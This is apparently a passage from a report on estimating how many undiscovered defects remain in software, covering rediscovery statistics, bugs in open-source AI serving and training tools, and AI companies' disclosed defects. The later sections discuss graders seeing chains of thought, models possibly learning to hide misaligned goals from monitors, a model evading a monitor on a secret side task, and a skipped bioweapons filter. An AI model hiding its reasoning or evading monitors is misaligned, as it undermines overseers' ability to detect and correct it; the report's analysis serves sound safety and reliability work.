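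He tested the estimators on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found reasonably low bias despite AFL's adaptive behaviour. But a single estimate can be far off. For libjpeg-turbo, the Chao1 estimate after 12 hours was that about 1,430 paths were left, and AFL found only 448 more by the end of the week. After 24 hours the estimate was about 107, and AFL then found about 300.

Forecasts can also fail when a fuzzer suddenly reaches a new part of the program. Ten minutes into the test, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would cover 71.7 percent of the program's statements by minute 15, but AFL covered 83.3 percent.

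Residual risk measures how likely a fuzzer's inputs are to trigger an unfound defect, not how many defects remain. A risk of 8 in 10 million could come from one defect triggered by 8 in 10 million inputs, or from 800 defects each triggered by one in a billion. It is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can read the code and construct an input that triggers a defect.

The result also depends on which defects the checking tool can detect. A tool for detecting memory errors won't detect a grader reading the chain of thought. Engineers could add a check that stops the program whenever this happens, and then estimate the chance that another test would trigger the check. Without it, a year of testing could produce no evidence about that defect.

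### How often people find the same vulnerability

Researchers have also studied repeated finds in real software, mostly to help governments decide whether to keep vulnerabilities secret. The two best-known studies appeared in 2017 and seem to disagree.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits from a private research group that RAND calls BUSBY. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and these vulnerabilities had no public fix when the group found them. Other people found and disclosed a median of 0.87 percent of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock over 90 days, and 5.76 percent over a year. About 40 percent became public over the full 14 years.

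*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted vulnerabilities that at least two parties had reported to the same project. The original version, based on more than 4,300 records, reported that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered within a year. Herr and colleagues revised the paper three months later because some of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. The table shows the corrected figures, which cover only serious vulnerabilities.

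| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The figure for OpenSSL, an encryption library, may be low partly because the project's records omit some duplicate discoveries. Two groups found its Heartbleed vulnerability within days of each other, but the project credited only one. Counting that case would raise the figure from 3.5 to 5.3 percent.

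The yearly figures are closer than they seem. Ablon and Bogart also ran a survival analysis on 127 of the exploits and estimated that they lasted 6.9 years on average before the vulnerability became public. Their model assumed a constant risk, so the chance of a vulnerability becoming public in a given year is 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5 percent. Their confidence interval for the average lifetime gives a range of about 11 to 17 percent.

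The survival analysis left out exploits whose status was unclear or whose vulnerability had disappeared when developers rewrote the code, while the 5.76 percent figure seems to include them in the total. That figure is also a median of yearly percentages, so a few years with many discoveries barely affect it. Anyone who needs the yearly risk of discovery for one vulnerability should probably consider the survival estimate as well as the 5.76 percent figure.

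The estimates still differ clearly over shorter periods. The survival analysis implies that someone else finds about 3.5 percent of vulnerabilities within 90 days, but other people had reported 9.5 percent of Chrome's vulnerabilities and 20.2 percent of Android's within three months.

Differences between the data sets probably explain much of this. BUSBY's researchers wanted vulnerabilities that would be useful in an attack, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public searchers look for different flaws with different techniques. Bug trackers contain a wider mix, including flaws that many people can find with the same tools. Bugcrowd, which runs programs that pay people for bug reports, gave Herr and colleagues a rediscovery rate of 16.9 percent for its most severe category and 28.1 percent for the next most severe.

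Public searchers also influence each other. When a well-known researcher finds a flaw in one component, others start looking there. Herr and colleagues therefore caution that the duplicate discoveries they counted may not be independent.

The two studies also stop counting rediscoveries at different points. A bug tracker rarely records another discovery once a fix is public, so a project that repairs bugs within a week leaves little time for a second report. A private vulnerability can stay unfixed for years, but the RAND study counts it as rediscovered only if somebody makes it public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that counting public disclosures doesn't quite measure how often hostile agencies find the same vulnerabilities in secret, which is what critics of government secrecy care about.

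Rediscovery rates can be used to estimate the total number of vulnerabilities, because the share of one group's finds that another group also finds is m/n₁ in the capture-recapture formula. Suppose the public finds 100 vulnerabilities in a product in one year. If these include 5.76 percent of the vulnerabilities found by a private group, the product has about 1,740 in total. If they include 13.5 percent, the total is about 740. Both estimates assume that the private group's vulnerabilities are as easy for the public to find as the others. If they are harder to find, both estimates are too high.

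### Duplicate finds by AI tools

Reports from 2026 suggest that people using AI tools often find the same bugs, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote in April that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue during its embargo, the period when developers keep a vulnerability secret while preparing a fix. He cited this to support the view that asking a model similar questions produces similar results, so people should treat vulnerabilities found this way as already public.

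In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the developer Douglas Bagnall (2026) gave a rough estimate that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

ROI AI (2026), an AI vendor, disagreed on the same mailing list. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicates. If a third of the bugs had been reported twice and the rest once, a quarter of the reports would be repeats, and 12 reports would have about a 3 percent chance of including no repeats. The project may have had fewer duplicates than Samba, or its developers may not have checked the reports yet.

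If every repeated bug in Samba had exactly two reports, there would be four reports for every three bugs, and two of the four would describe bugs reported only once. The Good-Turing chance that the next report is new would therefore be about 50 percent. The Chao1 estimate would be that people had found about 60 percent of the bugs. That percentage is unreliable. The true share is probably lower if many of the searchers used similar models, and it may be higher if fixes came out before other people could report the same bugs.

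More duplicates could mean that AI tools are starting to run out of bugs to find in a program, or that many people are running similar tools and finding the same small fraction of the many bugs that exist. The number of duplicates alone isn't enough to tell which. Before language models became common, Ablon and Bogart noted that different researchers could often find the same vulnerabilities, even deeply buried ones, if they use the same techniques.

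Different AI searches can still find different bugs, as those OpenAI found in Firefox 159 suggest. Better evidence would come from running one model several times on a fixed version of a program, then a different model on the same version. If two runs of the same model shared 80 percent of the bugs they found but the two models shared only 20 percent, an estimate of the remaining bugs based only on the first model's runs would be much too low. Maintainers could also record which model and instructions each reporter used.

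### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on which finds people recorded and whether they kept the duplicates.

| Available data | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate searches of the same version | Capture-recapture | Both searches favour the same defects, so the estimate is too low |
| Many reports, including duplicates | Good-Turing for the next report, Chao1 for a minimum total | Fixes or shared tools distort the number of repeats |
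| A fuzzing test with a count for each path or crash | Good-Turing for the next input | An attacker can choose inputs that the fuzzer would rarely generate |
| Discovery dates, with no duplicates | A growth model, if the record is long enough | Changes in search effort look like changes in the stock |
| One short search, with no duplicates | None of these; planted defects can measure its sensitivity | The planted defects may be easier to find than real ones |

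With three or more searches, an analyst can apply capture-recapture to each pair. If pairing two manual reviews gives an estimate of 90 defects in total, but pairing either one with an AI search gives 300, the reviewers probably tend to find the same defects. Similar estimates from every pair are reassuring, but all the searches could still be missing the same kinds of defects.

These methods cannot count defects that none of the searches could have found. If the invented system at the start had another 1,000 such defects, the teams would still find 40 and 30 defects, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100.

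At an AI company, an estimate of unfound defects could miss defects in code that nobody was allowed to search, failures that occur only when thousands of machines run together, and behaviour that nobody recognizes as a mistake. For example, if two security teams both assume that a grader is supposed to read the chain of thought, neither will report it. The estimate also leaves out defects that engineers introduce after the search. Analysts should therefore state which software version and search methods the estimate covers, and describe the result as the number of defects those methods could find.

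## Defect records of open-source AI training and serving software

Open-source training and serving software is the closest public reference class for an AI company's private systems. Its defect records are shorter than those of Linux or Firefox, and they cover some kinds of defects much better than others. Users quickly report a serving engine that crashes, but a training run that starts from the wrong weights may finish without anyone noticing.

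### How much code there is

Cesarano and Monperrus counted 82.6 million lines of code in the 48 projects of their reference stack and another 309 million in their dependencies, about 392 million in total. To choose the projects, they listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, such as storing models or scheduling training runs, and used a language model to help find candidates for each job. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then traced dependencies with package managers and counted lines of code, excluding comments, blank lines and generated files.

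Any one deployment probably runs only a small part of this code. The stack covers every stage from data collection to logging, and 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure such as container and monitoring software. A company that only serves a finished model doesn't need data-labelling tools. Even in the libraries it uses, much of the code supports other hardware or models, or functions it never calls.

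Two omissions also lower the total. Cesarano and Monperrus didn't trace the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, and their dependency graph leaves out the GPU drivers that programs load while running.

The rate per thousand lines depends heavily on which lines are counted. Suppose people find 500 vulnerabilities a year in the whole stack, all of them in the 20 million lines that a deployment runs (both figures are invented). The annual rate is 0.0013 per thousand lines if the analyst divides by all 392 million lines, and 0.025, about 20 times as high, if the analyst divides by only the 20 million.

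Vulnerabilities in the supporting packages can exist for years before they become public. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open language models and collected 890 known vulnerabilities in the 482 Python packages they used. The median time from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

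This difference doesn't show that people search AI dependencies less carefully. The later study could include vulnerabilities that took longer to find, and some of the packages, including those in Python's standard library, are much older than today's language models.

About three-quarters of the repositories that declared their dependencies in a configuration file included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Only 17.3 percent of all the repositories had accepted any code change related to a vulnerability.

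### Google's count of vulnerabilities

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) also gives the figure for agent frameworks, which developers use to build programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools.

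| Software | Disclosed January–August 2026 | Common flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Agent frameworks, such as Flowise and Langflow | 782 | A malicious prompt or workflow file reaches a component that runs code |
| Serving software, such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM | 212 | Interfaces that need no login, or servers that attackers can trick into sending requests |
| Other AI-related software | More than 500 | – |

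The two types of flaw listed for serving software make up nearly a quarter of its 212 vulnerabilities. They can let an attacker get past a firewall, use up GPU time or copy a model's weights.

Google's totals imply fewer than 48 disclosures a month for AI-related software in 2025 and more than 187 a month in 2026, at least 3.9 times as many. Disclosures for all software nearly doubled over the same periods. Agent frameworks explain much of the difference. Without them, AI-related software still had about 90 disclosures a month in 2026, nearly twice the upper limit of 48 for 2025, which includes agent frameworks. The figures can't show whether the increase came from new products, more searching or worse code.

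Attackers are known to have exploited only a few of the 2,076 vulnerabilities. Help Net Security names one in LiteLLM, which let attackers take over the host machine and steal credentials, and two in Langflow. Google had seen no attack on AI infrastructure that used a vulnerability before a fix existed. Across all software, Google observed exploitation of only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The same rate would give about five out of 2,076, so the low numbers for AI software aren't evidence that attackers ignore it.

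The result also depends on what counts as AI software. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report on Trend Micro's website, lists 3,127 CVE entries for GPUs and other AI hardware. It gives this as 51.4 percent of the total, which implies about 6,080 entries, nearly three times Google's total. The report's categories overlap, since the five largest add up to 125 percent. It also lists vLLM under "LLM tools", even though it has a separate category for inference engines. Matching these figures to Google's 212 would require the underlying entries.

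TrendAI's 1,624 entries for machine-learning frameworks include some for TensorFlow, an older training library that had a burst of advisories around 2021. An estimate of the current rate for PyTorch should exclude that burst.

Google's figure of 212 doesn't give a rate for a single serving system either, because it covers an unstated number of products. It also omits defects with no security impact, which far outnumber security defects in the bug trackers of serving engines.

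### Bugs in five serving engines

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined bugs of every kind in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*. They started with 2,488 closed reports that the projects had labelled as bugs by 1 December 2024, and drew a random sample from each engine large enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points. They removed only 29 of the 958 sampled reports for describing user mistakes, requesting features or containing too little information, so the labels were fairly reliable.

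Two researchers sorted the remaining 929 bugs by symptom and cause, and a third settled disagreements. The table's second column of figures covers bugs that appeared while the engine was starting a service or answering requests, not during installation or conversion of a model's file format. A few bugs had more than one symptom.

| Symptom | All bugs | While serving |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 (65%) | 363 (55%) |
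| Unexpected output | 122 (13%) | 121 (18%) |
| A feature fails | 107 (11%) | 93 (14%) |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 (6%) | 53 (8%) |
| Engine stops responding | 35 (4%) | 30 (5%) |
| Silent error | 12 (1%) | 4 (1%) |

Overall, 35 percent of the bugs did not cause a crash. The 45 percent in the second column is more relevant for a company whose engine is already in service, because about 90 percent of the installation and conversion bugs caused crashes, and engineers usually deal with those before any user sends a request.

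Faulty implementation of the engine's functions was the most common category of causes, with 432 cases (41 percent). In vLLM, for example, a model produced the wrong output because the software miscalculated the positions of pieces of text in a sequence. Incompatible hardware, versions or packages caused 301 cases (29 percent), and configuration problems caused 242 (23 percent). Input and output processing caused 41, and memory and other resource management caused 37.

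Bugs in input and output processing are a small group, and only 16 of them caused crashes. Filters and monitors depend on the same kind of processing, so a crash count would be a poor measure of defects in them.

Users could recognize most of the unexpected outputs without special tools. Of the 102 bugs that produced unexpected text, 37 garbled the characters, 20 produced meaningless text, 15 made answers too short or too long, and 13 repeated the same string. The other 17 gave different results under settings that should have produced identical output. A fluent but slightly wrong answer or a missing entry in a monitoring log would be much harder to notice.

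Liu and colleagues treated engines equally in their sample, regardless of size. vLLM had 48 percent of the labelled reports but only 31 percent of the bugs examined, so the pooled percentages describe the sample better than all reported bugs. They also left out open reports, which probably include many of the hardest bugs to diagnose.

They found correlations above 0.5 between the engines' distributions of symptoms and causes, and concluded that the engines share bug patterns. This is some evidence for using one engine's record to estimate the mix of bugs in another. But a fairly high correlation isn't surprising when there are only six types of symptom and crashes are so common overall. The correlations also don't show whether the engines have similar numbers of bugs per month or per line.

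### A training bug that raised no error

Training software can run the wrong calculation for weeks. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in loading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Some of the model's layers contain 32 smaller networks, called experts. When the training framework read the published file, it swapped the rows and columns of one table of weights in every expert. The tables were square, so checking their dimensions could not detect the swap.

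The damaged model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. It still fell during training, and the run passed a test of training stability. An engineer who knew the correct starting value would have noticed the problem, but checking only that the loss fell would not have revealed it. An AI agent found the bug by reading the conversion code, and a comparison with an independent implementation of the model confirmed it.

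Another bug was in the mask that training software uses to select which parts of an example conversation the model should learn to produce. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the mask left out the marker that ends a reply, so the model was not trained to stop. The same kind of mistake could leave out the assistant's refusal of a dangerous request. The loss on the remaining text would still fall, so a falling loss would not rule out the mistake.

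These cases come from a validation system that Amazon uses before its teams train newly released models. In September and October 2026, Amazon tested 13 combinations of five models and three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The next table shows which part of the testing found each problem first.

| Part of the testing | Problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each part of training with a trusted reference | 36 | 29 |
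| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Watching whole training runs | 21 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run checks. A company that monitored its training software only for crashes and unstable runs would therefore miss most of the problems in the last column.

The average is about 4.7 problems per combination of framework and model, 2.5 of them silent. This is a useful starting estimate for the first test of a new model on public training software. It is probably too high for software that engineers have used with the same model for a year, since 28 of the 61 problems appeared in parts specific to the new models. The combinations also aren't independent, because one defect in a framework can affect several models.

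A figure based on public bug trackers would be lower, because 19 of the 61 problems had neither a public fix nor a report by the time of the study. The other 42 had a fix or a report in the project responsible. Amazon had been the first to raise only eight of those, so people outside Amazon already knew about 34 problems that were still present in the versions tested.

### What other studies of silent errors measured

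Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from GitHub reports and discussion forums. Users' own code and the training frameworks each caused 32 percent. Mathematical operations and hardware each caused 12 percent, compilers 8 percent and other factors 4 percent. A company that studies only the frameworks' records will therefore miss the many errors that its own engineers introduce when they use the frameworks.

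The 88 cases show where such errors can occur, but not how often. Jiang and colleagues searched for words such as "silent" and "correctness" and kept well-documented cases whose causes were already known. Compiler errors may be more common than the sample suggests. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), earlier research mostly covered users' programs and libraries, with little on compilers.

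One of the 88 defects affected BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs over three and a half months in 2022. The training divided most layers among several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small ones, and those copies should have stayed identical. A bug in DeepSpeed, the training library, limited the size of updates to these small layers on only the first GPU, so the copies gradually diverged.

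The loss looked normal, and the developers found the problem after 10 days while investigating something else. They needed at least nine more days to combine the different copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised test loss by 2.7 percent after 2,000 training steps and 4.7 percent after 4,000.

A bug in training software can go unnoticed in the loss curve for a long time. In an example from *TTrace* (2025), the loss of a training program with a silent bug stayed close to that of a correct program for many steps.

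Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from example programs and checks whether a new training run follows them. One rule is that copies of the same weights on different GPUs must stay equal. The tool detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within a single training step. Existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown errors in popular training libraries, and the libraries' developers confirmed all six.

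People had already noticed and diagnosed all 20 silent errors, so the tool's detection of 18 of them doesn't estimate its sensitivity to silent errors in general. The tool also needs examples that behave correctly in the relevant respect. To infer that a grader must never read the chain of thought, it would need training runs in which the software kept the chain of thought from the grader.

### How silent errors change the base rate

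The share of silent errors in a record depends heavily on how people searched, as three records show.

| Record | How the defects came to light | Share with wrong results or silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engines, Liu and colleagues | Closed bug reports | 14% |
| Four deep-learning frameworks, an earlier study that Wen and colleagues cite | Fixed bugs | 24% |
| Three training frameworks, Wen and colleagues | Tests that included comparison with a reference | 52% |

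The studies define their categories differently and cover different software, so the increase from 14 to 52 percent doesn't measure the effect of better searching. But a crash gives people a reason to write a report, while a wrong result does so only if someone knows what the right one would have been. Silent defects will therefore usually make up a larger share of undiscovered defects than of recorded ones.

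Suppose a system has 1,000 defects, and people find 80 percent of those that cause crashes but only 10 percent of the silent ones.

| Invented figures | Crashing defects | Silent defects | Silent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the software | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Found | 560 | 30 | 5% |
| Still unfound | 140 | 270 | 66% |

Of the 410 unfound defects, 270 are silent, but applying the 5 percent figure from the bug tracker would give an estimate of about 20.

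Analysts should therefore estimate the base rates of crashes and silent errors separately. The bug tracker may be adequate for crashes. To estimate the rate of silent errors, analysts need to know which results the company compared with an independent reference, how often it did so, and how many mistakes it found this way.

A suitable reference implementation isn't always available. Wen and colleagues compared training calculations with public implementations of each model, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no such implementation in the versions they tested, so they could not check its layers this way. A company that designs its own model would usually have to write a second implementation itself. If the same engineers write both, they may make the same mistake in each.

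### One mistake in several serving engines

Public AI projects also copy each other's code, so their defect counts aren't independent. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes the best-documented example, a flaw in several serving engines. In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack received messages over a network and opened them with pickle, a Python tool for storing and loading data. Pickle can run commands hidden in the data it loads, and Llama Stack didn't check who had sent a message, so an attacker who could reach the connection could run commands on the server.

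Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in engines from other organizations. In some cases, developers had copied whole files. The developers of SGLang, another popular engine, noted in a comment at the top of its vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM. Modular had borrowed from both engines for its Max Server.

The four flaws with CVE entries can serve as a small worked series. The severity scores run from 0 to 10.

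| Product | Date | CVE entry | Severity | Months after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 or 9.3 | 0 |
| vLLM | May 2025 | CVE-2025-30165 | Critical | 7 |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | CVE-2025-23254 | 9.3 | 7 |
| Max Server | June 2025 | CVE-2025-60455 | – | 8 |

**Finds per year.** The series has one find in 2024 and three in 2025. Oligo's researchers found the later cases by looking for a pattern they already knew, so the increase isn't evidence that the software got worse. The total also depends on the counting rule. It is one if the analyst counts original mistakes, four if they count CVE entries, and six if they count affected products and include SGLang, whose fixes Oligo called incomplete, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, which had no fix.

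**Severity.** The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. An analyst who counts only vulnerabilities scored 9 or higher would include or exclude the flaw depending on whose score they used. Oligo describes all the flaws as critical, but it sells a product that detects this pattern.

The advisories don't show when developers introduced the flaw, so they don't establish how long it existed. If vLLM's code already contained it in October 2024, it remained there for at least seven months after Meta fixed the same mistake. Tracing the history of the flawed lines may not date the original mistake either. In SGLang, for example, the trace would stop at the day developers added the copied file.

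If each of the four products had 500,000 lines of code (an invented figure), the rate would be 0.002 per thousand lines counting all four finds, or 0.0005 counting only the one original mistake. Neither rate covers all vulnerabilities in these products, because the series follows only one kind of flaw.

Copying also makes forecasts less certain. For independent finds that follow a Poisson model, the standard deviation is the square root of the count. If the original mistakes follow that model but each produces a group of copies, the standard deviation of the total is approximately

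√(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²)

where k is the number of original mistakes and cᵢ is the number of products that contain mistake i. Suppose a year's record has 24 advisories. If they are all independent, the standard deviation is 4.9, and a forecast for the next year would have a 95 percent range of about 14 to 34. If they come from six mistakes that each affected four products, the standard deviation is 9.8 and the range is about 5 to 43.

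An analyst should record both the original mistakes and the affected products. Counting original mistakes is better for testing a trend, because one faulty file copied into several products can otherwise look like a sudden increase in defects. The number of affected products is more useful when planning repairs, since each copy needs its own fix.

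## Defects that AI companies have reported in their own systems

Bug trackers for open-source projects show little about the private parts of an AI company's software. The direct evidence about those parts comes from a small set of accounts that the companies have published and a few findings by outsiders. Most of the accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The table lists the main cases that became public between September 2025 and November 2026, starting with training, then serving and testing.

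| Defect | Introduced | Found | Known extent | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: graders saw reasoning, first error | During training of Opus 4.6 | – | Very few attempts, mostly late in training | – |
| Anthropic: graders saw reasoning, separate error | By the training of Opus 4.6 | By April 2026 | About 8% of attempts for Mythos Preview | Date of discovery |
| OpenAI: graders saw reasoning | By the training of GPT-5.4 | 2026, by a new scan of past runs | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Amount of training |
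| Anthropic: training taught bad examples | During training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before release | One early stage, which Anthropic repeated | – |
| Anthropic: traffic skipped biological-weapons filters | May 2025 | By April 2026 | 133 million exchanges | Whether similar gaps remain |
| Anthropic: requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | After user complaints | Up to 16% of one model's requests | Number of users |
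| Anthropic: wrong characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | After user complaints | Three models | Share of requests |
| Anthropic: software dropped the likeliest word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | After user complaints | One model, possibly three | Share of requests |
| OpenAI: customers could extract hidden reasoning | – | August 2026, by outsiders | – | How OpenAI fixed it |
| Anthropic: tests had internet access | By January 2026 | July and August 2026, by reviewing transcripts | Four incidents in seven runs | Number of milder cases |

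### Graders that saw the chain of thought

OpenAI's researchers have tested the effects of rewarding or penalizing a model's chain of thought during training. They report, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that training a model not to think about cheating could improve its performance in the short run, but that some misbehaviour remained and the model could learn to hide its intent.

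In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the published test report for its model Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on chains of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had broken this rule for newer models. Reward code had received the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

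The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It probably dates from around January 2026 or earlier, because Anthropic was already testing an early version of Opus 4.6 that month. A separate error had also exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning, though in far fewer episodes.

Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. That is hard to call a defect, since the software may have done what its developers intended.

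Exposing a model's reasoning to the code that computes its reward doesn't always influence training. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same reward whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. But in some cases the code that received the reasoning included preference models, which score how good a response is, and the reasoning could have affected their scores.

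*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes new estimates that Anthropic published in August. The share of episodes that exposed reasoning and that Anthropic then used for training was 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6, 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 percent for Opus 4.8, and 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic added that it had found more sources of exposure after previously believing it had removed almost all of them.

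The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8 percent reported in April, even though Anthropic had found additional sources in the meantime. The April figure may include episodes that Anthropic generated but never used for training, or Anthropic may have revised its estimate. An analyst should record both numbers with their definitions. The estimates vary 25-fold with no clear trend, and they don't show whether the later models were exposed before or after Anthropic discovered the problem.

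An 8 percent error would have been easy to find. Someone who knew what to look for and read 100 randomly chosen grader inputs would have had a more than 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.92^100) of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought. For the 0.2 percent share in Opus 4.6, the chance would have been only 18 percent, and a 95 percent chance would have required reading about 1,500 inputs. The larger error therefore probably lasted because nobody was making this check.

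In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In its tests, when the model used a long chain of thought, it completed a secret side task without a monitor noticing about 3.8 percent of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the rise can't be attributed to the exposure alone. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially damaged people's ability to monitor the model through its reasoning, but saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

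### OpenAI's scan of past training

OpenAI found the same kind of defect in 2026. It had built a system that automatically detects when a model's chain of thought is graded during training. It ran the system on past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several models it had already released.

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, before publishing them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's evidence that the defect did little harm:

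- OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different instructions.
- A score for how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
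- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately let training put pressure on the reasoning. Various amounts of training failed to change the properties it studied. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern that the discovery had raised about deploying the models. Its remaining concern was about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, if graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3 percent of the time because of their instructions, the comparison can't rule out that access changes 1 percent of scores.

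Small effects could matter because the training runs are so large. In a hypothetical case from the review, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the attempts scored by the faulty grader, and the grader penalizes only those attempts. The model could then learn to stop mentioning such goals while still having them, and the monitoring score might not change.

The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts and would mark down 0.1 percent of those, or 15 in every million attempts overall. The review gives 150 in a million, which would be correct if the grader marked down 1 percent of the attempts it scored. It argues that even this fraction of the run might be more training than almost any published experiment on the subject had used. Correcting the number weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since outsiders don't know how large the run was. If the run covered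 ten trillion tokens (pieces of text), as the review guesses, 15 in a million would still be 150 million tokens.

Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the training had taught the models to hide such things. It suggested that OpenAI repeat its experiments, this time on rare statements about misaligned goals, which may respond to training differently from the properties OpenAI had studied.

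The evidence's persuasiveness also depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI withheld the amount of training because that information is commercially sensitive, though it answered Redwood Research's most important questions in a revised version. According to the review, the evidence looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the missing facts are favourable, but would not convince one who suspects that OpenAI reported only the facts that supported its conclusion.

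Redwood Research was more worried about the companies' processes than about the harm from this defect. It repeated two of its researchers' criticism that Anthropic's safety assessments will become untrustworthy if the company can't be confident that development is going to plan. They expected such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI. They also said they were very glad Anthropic had reported its errors openly, because this helps outsiders trust it.

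Fixing the grader may not end the effects, since companies train some new models partly on the outputs of older ones. A model whose reasoning has become less informative could pass that flaw on to its successors. Defect lifetime is usually measured only until the fix, so it can understate how long a training defect matters. But the review also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake, because rewarding a model's answers can change its reasoning even if no grader reads that reasoning.

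### Bad training examples and a skipped filter

thezvi describes another training defect from Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had prepared conversations in which the model's earlier turns contained bad behaviour. Training was supposed to teach the model only to admit the behaviour afterwards, but a bug made the training software give all the model's turns full weight, so it also taught the bad behaviour. This defect is similar to the faulty mask in public training software that left out the end of each reply, except that here the software included text it should have left out.

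After this stage, the model was about twice as likely to continue from a harmful beginning as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug, which largely corrected the behaviour, and then restarted training from a point before the faulty data. The new run produced Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Unlike the exposure of reasoning, this defect clearly affected behaviour that Anthropic routinely measures, and the company caught it before releasing a model.

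A defect in Anthropic's serving stack kept its filters for biological-weapons information from running on some conversations between its models and staff at companies that supply it with human feedback. The filters did not run because this traffic was labeled as internal use. According to thezvi, the gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates it from May 2025 to April 2026, an average of more than 350,000 unfiltered exchanges a day.

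Anthropic's main concern was that there might be other gaps like this one. To find this gap, someone would have had to compare the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the filters checked. A count of blocked exchanges would not have revealed it, because the affected exchanges never reached the filters.

### Three serving bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of defects in a company's serving stack. All three bugs made answers worse, and their effects overlapped.

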